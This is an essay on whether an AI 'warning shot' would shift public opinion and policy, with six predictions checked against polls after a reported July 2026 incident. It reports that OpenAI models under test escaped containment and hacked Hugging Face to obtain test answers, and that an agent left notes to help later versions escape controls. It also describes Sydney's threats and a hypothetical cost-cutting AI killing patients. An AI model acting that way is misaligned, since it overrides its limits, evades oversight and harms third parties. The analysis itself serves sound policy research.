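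On this account, Fukushima changed the law in Germany because opponents of nuclear power there had a party, an imminent election and a phase-out plan that parliament had passed once before. Public opinion mattered too, because a government that fears losing votes has a reason to act quickly. But the groups in Birkland's cases had mostly done their work before the event. Because a shift in opinion after a disaster can fade within weeks, a campaign that starts drafting its bill on the day of the accident will often be too late.

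## What should we expect from an AI warning shot?

An AI warning shot will probably make people more worried about society than about themselves, and most of that worry will probably fade within months unless something similar happens. Whether the law also changes depends on who is ready to use the event to push for it. People who fear advanced AI disagree about how well that push would go, and some think it is a mistake to count on a warning shot at all.

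### Sputnik and the case for hope

People who hope for a warning shot think governments won't restrain AI until it does visible damage, so they want that damage to be early and limited. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expects a "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, according to Futurism's *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (2026). He imagines an AI-powered attack on the electricity supply that temporarily brings down the financial system, and he thinks it might make world leaders take notice. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the head of an AI company who privately sees a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case. The executive thinks that without one, governments will stay out until a much worse catastrophe.

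The usual precedent for an AI warning shot is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. Americans already knew vaguely that the Soviets had hydrogen bombs and had tested a long-range missile that August, but few took this seriously until a Soviet satellite was overhead. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. *40,000 reasons to worry about AI safety*, an EA Forum post, describes the hoped-for AI equivalent, a crisis that leads to massive investment in safety research and regulation.

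But Sputnik made Americans afraid of losing a race, and they responded by going faster. The same post describes the argument that AI will have its own Sputnik moment, which would set off a race towards dangerous systems. There was a hint of this after the July 2026 incident. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence.

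Other precedents suggest, as Birkland's did, that preparation matters more than the size of the shock. The blog The Option Space compared several crises to see when they lead to international agreements. The table adds Sputnik to the blog's cases.

| Event | What stood ready beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | A science agency whose founders had wanted far more money | More spending on science and education |
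| Three Mile Island, 1979 | National regulators and an organised anti-nuclear movement | Stricter American rules and an industry inspection body, but no treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | A UN forum, and profitable substitutes for the chemicals responsible | The Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty, in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Soviet Union had already joined | Two binding conventions within five months |
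| COVID-19, from 2020 | The World Health Organization, but governments at odds over the virus's origin | A treaty in 2025, without enforcement powers or American participation |

The comparison uses a handful of cases, which the blog chose partly because they were well known. Still, AI has no equivalent of the atomic energy agency, which has both the experts to investigate an accident and the standing to bring rival governments together.

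### Elmore: people need a picture of the danger first

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects the hope for warning shots in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025). She finds it callous to wish for a disaster, and thinks one warns only people who already have an idea of what it means. They have to quickly recognise it as evidence that they already know would confirm the danger, and see from it what they should do next.

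Elmore imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it has decided that this would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Her own warning shot was ChatGPT. She had followed the debate over whether computers could master human language, so she understood what it meant when a computer could hold a conversation. She quit her job and started campaigning within months.

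The best reply to Elmore is that a disaster can itself teach people what they need to know to understand it. Roush (1994), in *Catastrophe and Control*, argues that heavy media coverage of the Bhopal gas leak and the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl taught ordinary citizens how complex technologies work and who controls them. Sometimes only a few officials need to understand. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* describes an early computer worm that spread far beyond its author's intentions and stunned the Pentagon's research agency, which led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team even though most of the public had no view about worms. But in these cases people could soon see what had gone wrong, unlike in Elmore's hospitals. Her argument is therefore strongest for incidents whose cause stays unclear for weeks.

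### Gwern: a warning shot is a conclusion

The writer Gwern makes a more basic objection in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*. People who say they will worry about AI after a warning shot are saying that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. Whether an incident counts as a warning shot depends on how people interpret it. When nothing terrible happens, they can conclude either that it was a narrow escape or that the danger was overblown.

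Gwern's example is "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. The threats were funny because the chatbot couldn't carry them out, just as a small child's threat to kill someone is funny. Adults can laugh at the child because nearly all children grow up to be safe, but nobody has that assurance about AI. Microsoft patched the behaviour, people joked about it, and then they got used to it.

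People can avoid the circularity by saying in advance what would count. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* does this by listing possible events with odds. For accidents involving AI assistants and AI employees, the post gives a 30 percent chance of a real alarm and another 30 percent chance of a lot of publicity but no real alarm. Gwern also excludes incidents that do serious harm, which he would call disasters. Hinton's blackout would hurt people, so Gwern's argument doesn't count against it.

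### Yudkowsky and Soares: the response may be weak or wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, once wrote that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI. As Grace (2021) explains the idea, fire alarms work mainly by making it socially acceptable to act on a possible fire, and Yudkowsky thought no event would do that for AI. He and Nate Soares now say that warning shots may come, but they expect the response to be minimal or to backfire (*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

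They cite COVID-19. Experts had warned for years about leaks from laboratories, including those that make viruses more dangerous to study them. Nobody could rule out that such a leak had started a pandemic that killed millions. Yet in August 2025 this research continued worldwide with few restrictions, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that any AI disaster humanity can recover from will probably involve a fairly weak system, so people may draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies could say that the danger was terrorists all along and that the world needed better AI for defence. In *The Lemoine Effect*, they add that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm too early. Others rightly dismiss it and keep dismissing it as the technology improves. They name the effect after Blake Lemoine,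 a Google engineer ridiculed for saying that a chatbot was sentient.

The post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* makes the strongest case that a major disaster caused by an AI laboratory would substantially curtail AI research. People blame nobody for pandemics because they seem natural, but they can blame a nuclear meltdown on the plant's owner. Three Mile Island didn't conclusively kill anyone, yet US regulators approved no new commercial reactors until 2012. The post argues that the political reaction would be ferocious if journalists could pin millions of deaths on a large technology company. Commenters object that public anger at nuclear power did little to stop nuclear weapons, and that a small accident, which is more likely, might not bring strong rules.

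Both sides could be right about different incidents. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* grades possible events by, among other things, whether people would notice them, blame AI for them and turn against its development. A pandemic made with AI scores poorly because investigators might never trace it to AI and people would want AI's help in ending it. Cyberattacks are a mixed case. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security world remembers it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline in the United States did no physical damage, but Americans noticed the fuel shortages and panic buying it caused. People would certainly notice Hinton's blackout, but if a hostile state had ordered it, they would probably direct their anger at that state. An accident inside one company, with victims and an obvious cause, looks more like Three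 Mile Island than like COVID-19.

### Could governments act without one?

Some campaigners think no warning shot is needed. With most technologies, politicians could wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives weren't at stake. But an AI that killed everyone would kill them too, so once leaders understand this, they should treat it like a possible war with a rival power. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want disarmament.

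The nuclear example also supports the opposite conclusion. Fear of a German bomb led the United States to build its own, and disarmament talks failed while the United States and the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs. Leaders who believe that AI is powerful may decide that they have to get it first. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Leaders also have the same difficulty as other people in seeing a general danger as a personal one.

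### Six predictions about public opinion

Research on risk supports predictions about how the public will react to an incident that makes national news, plainly involves AI and falls short of catastrophe. It can't settle how governments will behave. Testing the predictions requires surveying the public with the same questions before and after such an incident. With 1,000 respondents in each survey, a change of less than about four percentage points could be due to chance.

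1. *Concern for society will rise more than fear for oneself.* This follows from the impersonal impact hypothesis, which fits how people reacted to a politician's warnings in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. The prediction is wrong if matched questions show personal fear rising as much as concern for society. It needs questions with room to move, and Gallup's question about fewer jobs has little left. An incident that froze everyone's bank account would be a hard test, because direct experience should then raise personal fear as well.

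2. *The rise will be larger among people near the harm.* Here "near" means likely to be hit next time, as it did for Americans in places vulnerable to climate change. After Elmore's hospital disaster, nurses and patients should react more than roofers. An equal rise in both groups would refute this. Normalisation predicts the opposite for some of those nearby, because people who work with AI every day have already seen it make many mistakes. Comparing heavy and light users within the affected industry would show which effect is stronger.

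3. *Without another incident, most of the rise will be gone within about three months.* The effects of heat waves and of the politician's warnings both faded within that time. If more than half of the rise remains after six months without a new incident, the prediction has failed. Two mechanisms disagree about what happens when incidents do repeat. Recent events weigh heavily in people's judgments, so repetition should keep concern high, but people also get used to things. Suppose an incident raises concern by 8 points, half of any rise fades in a month, and there is one incident a month. If people react equally each time, concern will stand 8, 12, 14 and 15 points above its starting level just after the first four incidents. If each reaction is 60 percent as strong as the last, the figures will be about 8, 9, 7 and 5, and concern will fall while the incidents continue.

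4. *People will read the event through their earlier views.* Plous (1991), in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, found that supporters and opponents of a technology could read about the same breakdown and both become surer of their position. Supporters noticed that the safeguards had worked, and opponents noticed that the breakdown had happened. Some people saw the July 2026 incident as proof of danger, while Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames poorly restricted agents and journalists who accepted the industry's story. The prediction fails if AI's supporters and critics move in the same direction by similar amounts. A useful baseline is the Fox News poll of January 2026 in Hendrix's collection, in which 64 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said the use of AI was moving too quickly. If the prediction is right,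 that ten-point gap should widen. However, people with unsettled views are easier to persuade, which could produce a broad shift instead. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a post written after Bing's early misbehaviour, hoped for such a shift because views on AI's dangers didn't yet follow party lines, and warned that they could split as views on climate change had.

5. *An incident without victims will raise concern less than a harmful one, and may lower it.* Near misses often make people relax. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, rubber seals had burned partway through on earlier flights, and, as a reader's comment on Schneier's post recalls, the effective reaction was that the missions had been safe. A harmless AI incident that raised concern as much as a harmful one, with similar news coverage, would count against the prediction. A vivid account of how close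 things came should work the other way. The first news stories may therefore decide which way opinion goes, and researchers could test this by showing different people different accounts of the same incident.

6. *Support for rules will grow without AI becoming a top issue.* The politician's warnings raised demand for action but not willingness to sign a petition, and attention seems to be more limited than concern. Flat support for regulation would refute the first half. The second half fails if AI joins the three or four issues that voters name most often, on a question that allows the same number of answers as before. That could happen quickly if, as Jain suggests, voters react once they feel the effects themselves. Government action could also reduce support for further rules, as it seems to have calmed Germans after Fukushima.

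## What happened to public opinion after AI agents broke into Hugging Face?

Americans' opinion of AI barely changed in the first days after the news. Worry was rising by September, but it had been rising before the incident too, and no published poll separates the incident's effect from other influences. Most people in one set of focus groups had never heard of the break-in, though many were horrified when they learned of it. Most of the six predictions are still untested.

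### A break-in that many people missed

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *A big week for AI denialism*, a Platformer newsletter column, says they were trying to get the answers to the test. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI didn't notice for days, according to the AI-generated summary in *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, an entry in the OECD's incident database.

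Hugging Face disclosed the break-in a few days after it happened, without saying whose AI was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* described it as an early example of a cyberattack that AI runs from start to finish. OpenAI's role became public the following week. Anyone who read only the first story could reasonably have assumed that criminals had used AI to attack Hugging Face, when in fact OpenAI had lost control of a test.

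People who did follow the story drew very different lessons from it. AI safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. The company's policy commits it to halt development at that level until it has specified stronger safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer when *Platformer* asked whether the models had reached it, but told *Fortune* that it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report.

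Hugging Face advised other companies to keep a capable AI model that they can run on their own computers. Safeguards had stopped leading models from helping it analyse the attack, so it had used a Chinese model instead. Nvidia's alliance of more than 40 companies and organisations grew out of the same frustration. Platformer sees the alliance mostly as lobbying for open models, which the American government was thinking of restricting. Some people took the break-in as a reason to share AI models more widely, while others wanted to halt development because of it.

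### Reasons people gave for not worrying

Platformer's columnist also posted on the social network Bluesky about a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently to help later versions escape the company's controls. Many of the replies were hostile.

Some people called the break-in a marketing stunt to advertise how powerful OpenAI's models are. Platformer disagrees, noting that OpenAI lost control of its models, that they hacked one of its partners, and that law enforcement got involved. Platformer finds it more plausible that OpenAI might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability, but doubts the gain would make up for having a model it can't control.

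Others argued that there is nothing to fear because software has no intentions. But the owner of a hacked server has the same problem whether or not the attack was intentional, and Platformer points out that a company can be responsible for its models' behavior without fully controlling them. A third group said the models were only imitating hacker stories from their training data. Platformer thinks this should worry people more, since it would mean that stories about dangerous AI can help create it.

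These were replies to one journalist on one network, so they don't show how common such views are. The columnist also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. He thinks the arguments let people stop thinking about a frightening subject, which is roughly what we would expect from Witte's model of fear. Telling some sceptics about something useful they could do would test that explanation. If fear is behind the dismissals, they should dismiss the incident less often, but if they don't believe the story, it should make no difference.

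YouGov asked people in Britain who bears the most responsibility when AI systems under test break into other organisations' computers. Fifty-six percent chose the company that built and deployed the AI, 14 percent the individual researchers or engineers, 8 percent the government or regulators, and 7 percent the company whose systems were breached. Fourteen percent didn't know. These answers add up to 99 percent, so almost nobody can have blamed AI in general, if that was an option.

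Blaming a careless company is less alarming than blaming the technology, because other companies might be more careful. It also gives people something to demand. Sixty-four percent wanted companies to be legally liable for damage caused by their AI, 61 percent wanted stricter rules on testing and 42 percent wanted independent audits before deployment. Only 24 percent favoured self-regulation. Without an earlier poll, we can't tell how many already wanted companies to face liability and stricter oversight.

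### What the story did in focus groups

That summer, the research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk with dial tests, in which people turn a dial to record how they feel about a script as they listen to it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

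In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, which had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

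An executive's warning is a forecast, and people can wonder what he gains from it because he sells the product, whereas the break-in had already happened. It mainly supports the first of the six beliefs that connect a feat to a personal stake, that the feat is real.

The evidence is weak, however. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. Between rounds, it also changed the script to admit that the risks sounded like science fiction and to call AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Some of the improvement may come from those changes. The reactions may also fade. Engagious measured them in the room, soon after a vivid account, and in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the effect of a politician's warnings had largely faded two months later.

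The story also had little room to increase support for AI policy, because people already supported the six proposed measures in the first round, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These measures included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch". Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but accepted specific rules, while some liberals doubted that companies would obey them.

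Elmore argued that a warning shot warns only people who already have a picture of the danger. These participants had one from films. Many brought up *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the script mentioned Hollywood. But a month after the break-in, most of them didn't know that anything like it had happened until someone told them.

### Polls before and after

Polls can show that opinion changed only if the same pollster repeats the same question, and very few meet this standard. YouGov asked Americans whether AI was advancing too quickly in a late-May poll for *The Economist* (YouGov, 2026) and again from 25 to 27 July (YouGov, 2026), days after OpenAI's role became known. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a University of Pennsylvania survey, both completed before then. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence,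 but They Don't Want It in Charge* covers a survey that was under way when the news broke. A dash in the table means there is no figure to report.

| Question | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 65% (29 May–1 June) | 63% (25–27 July) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March), 68% (June–July) | – |
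| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March), 39% (June–July) | – |
| Rutgers: angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (5 July–1 August, so partly before) |
| AP-NORC, reported by the Associated Press: AI is developing too fast | – | 64% (24–28 September) |
| Quinnipiac University: concerned that AI could threaten human survival | – | 73% (September) |

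Only the first row has a clear figure for both before and after the break-in, and it shows no rise. Each YouGov poll has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about 4.7. The true change was probably between a seven-point fall and a three-point rise.

That doesn't rule out a strong reaction among people who knew about the break-in. If a quarter of Americans had heard of it by then, and the share of that group who thought AI was moving too quickly rose by ten points, the national figure would have risen by only 2.5 points, which YouGov could easily have missed. The figures also vary for other reasons. A similar YouGov question in early May had put the share at 71 percent, and three weeks later it was six points lower.

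Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys that recruited people at random. He leaves out polls like YouGov's because anyone can sign up to their panels, which can bias the results badly. Four of the five surveys finished before OpenAI's role was known. Pew ran one of those four in June but published it in mid-September, so readers could easily mistake it for a reaction to the summer's events.

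According to CBS News (2026), 65 percent of Americans polled in May expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 67 percent doubted that government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately. In September, CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The results released in May include no such question. Pollsters often start asking about a danger only once it is in the news, so the questions most relevant to a sudden event commonly lack a baseline.

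Annenberg could provide the best test by surveying the same people again, since 1,241 of them answered both of the first two waves. With two earlier results, researchers could subtract the existing trend. The share who thought the government had done too little rose by about three points between spring and summer, a change that could be due to chance. If that share reached 71 percent in a third wave, the trend alone could explain it. If it reached 78 percent, something else would have added about seven points, though not necessarily the break-in.

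Rutgers surveyed 5,154 people between 5 July and 1 August, so its researchers could compare answers given before and after the news, but the published results combine them. Its previous figures date from late 2024, and a rise in anger over more than a year and a half can't be attributed to the survey's last ten days.

By September there were clearer signs of growing worry, including a YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But this rise became apparent two months after the break-in and could have many causes.

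### Personal fear

Even less is known about whether people felt more at risk themselves. In YouGov's late May poll, 41 percent expected AI's effects on the economy to be mostly or entirely negative, and 17 percent expected them to be positive. For their own lives, 35 percent expected a negative effect and 37 percent a positive one. That gives a baseline, but YouGov's summary of its July poll has no new figures for either question. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29 percent worried about losing their job or hours to AI, but Annenberg dropped the question in the summer.

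Gallup's August poll found that more workers feared for their jobs than a year earlier, but Quinnipiac's polls had already found a similar rise by March, before the incident.

Jobs are also the wrong thing to ask about, because someone who reads that AI agents broke into a company's computers has more reason to fear for her medical records than for her job. Annenberg's summer survey provides a baseline for privacy concerns too. Sixty-nine percent of respondents expected AI to be bad for personal privacy and data security, the highest share for any of the survey's six subjects.

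Quinnipiac's question about human survival is harder to classify, because a threat to everyone is also a threat to the respondent. In September, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI threatening humans, though in the break-in AI did harm without anyone telling it to.

### Other things that changed that summer

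Public opinion of AI was already getting worse. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to increase the number of jobs fell from 14 to 5 percent between 2025 and May 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The share of adults who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent in the year to March (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Opposition to new data centres rose faster, from 49 to 61 percent between Annenberg's two survey waves.

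After July, Anthropic as well as OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Associated Press reports that leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in September, and that data centres became a prominent issue in the November midterm campaign. News of layoffs could also have raised worry. Any poll from September or October measures the combined effect of all this.

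Other news may have drawn attention away from the break-in at Hugging Face, a website for software developers, and hidden some of its effect on public opinion. In the poll behind AP-NORC's *State of Facts 2026 Topline* (2026), which began within days of the story, 60 percent of Americans were closely following news about the cost of living and 40 percent were closely following news about U.S. involvement overseas.

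### What governments did

The European response has the clearest link to the break-in. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

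Birkland's account of focusing events helps explain why Europe could act. The EU had already passed its AI Act, and on 2 August, three weeks after the break-in, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers. Regulators therefore didn't need a new law. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers models under test, so the Act may not apply to this kind of incident.

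On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, then agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

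It isn't clear whether the break-in led to the accord. The eleven weeks between them also included the executives' calls for a slowdown and much of the midterm campaign. The accord is weaker than what many voters wanted even before the break-in. In June, the poll in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. The institute is an advocacy group, and people who prefer standards to deregulation might still accept a voluntary accord.

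### The six predictions checked

1. *Concern for society will rise more than fear for oneself: untested.* No pollster has published matched questions about society and the respondent from both before and after the incident. Repeating YouGov's questions from May would help, but a break-in at a technology company might not change what people expect for the economy. A better pair would ask about the chance of AI disrupting the country's computer systems and the chance of it exposing the respondent's own data.

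2. *The rise will be larger among people near the harm: untested.* Those most likely to be hit next time include people who work in computer security and those whose employers store files on sites like Hugging Face. Pollsters haven't reported their views separately. The technology industry did respond quickly, as the prediction would suggest, but its companies also had commercial reasons to do so. Among daily users of AI, 48 percent told Rutgers that they were worried, about the same as the half of all adults who did, but there is no figure from just before the incident for comparison.

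3. *Without another incident, most of the rise will be gone within about three months: untested.* YouGov's July poll found no rise that could fade. The prediction also assumed that nothing similar would happen, and the later disclosures broke that condition, so this case can no longer test it. If the worry that YouGov reported in September was a delayed reaction to the break-in, it would be a different pattern from the heat waves, whose effect was largest at once.

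4. *People will read the event through their earlier views: borne out in online and industry reactions, untested in polls.* Supporters of open models, safety experts and sceptics each found support for what they already thought. The polls are less clear. The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly grew from 5 points to 12 between late May and late July, but each party's share of the sample is only about 500 people, and chance could explain a change of that size.

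The parties have moved apart over a longer period. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. In Rutgers' surveys, Democrats and Republicans swapped places on confidence in AI between 2024 and 2026. Most of this change probably happened before July. The focus groups are evidence against the prediction, since the same story persuaded both conservatives and liberals. Perhaps people split over an event more when they hear about it from their own side than when everyone hears the same account.

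5. *An incident without victims will raise concern less than a harmful one, and may lower it: untested, with weak support for the claim about vivid accounts.* Testing the main claim would require a harmful AI incident with similar coverage. It is also debatable whether this one was harmless. The OECD's database counts it as an incident with actual harm, because it involved damage to property and disruption, but Hugging Face said at first that it had found no sign of tampering with its public models. Most people would have noticed nothing. The prediction also held that a vivid account of the danger would raise concern, and that is what seems to have happened in the August focus groups.

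6. *Support for rules will grow without AI becoming a top issue: untested on support, and consistent so far on the ranking of issues.* Support was already so high that it had little room to grow. In June, 86 percent of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that they wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. In September, Quinnipiac University found the same share in favour of independent safety standards, but the questions are different and the match is a coincidence.

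In October's AP-NORC poll, AI still ranked far behind the economy among the issues that mattered most to voters. This fits the prediction, though only an earlier poll in the same format could show whether AI was climbing. Some people who want rules may also see no way to get them. The Associated Press quotes a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." About four in ten adults trust neither party to handle AI, so even voters who care about it may not know whom to vote for.
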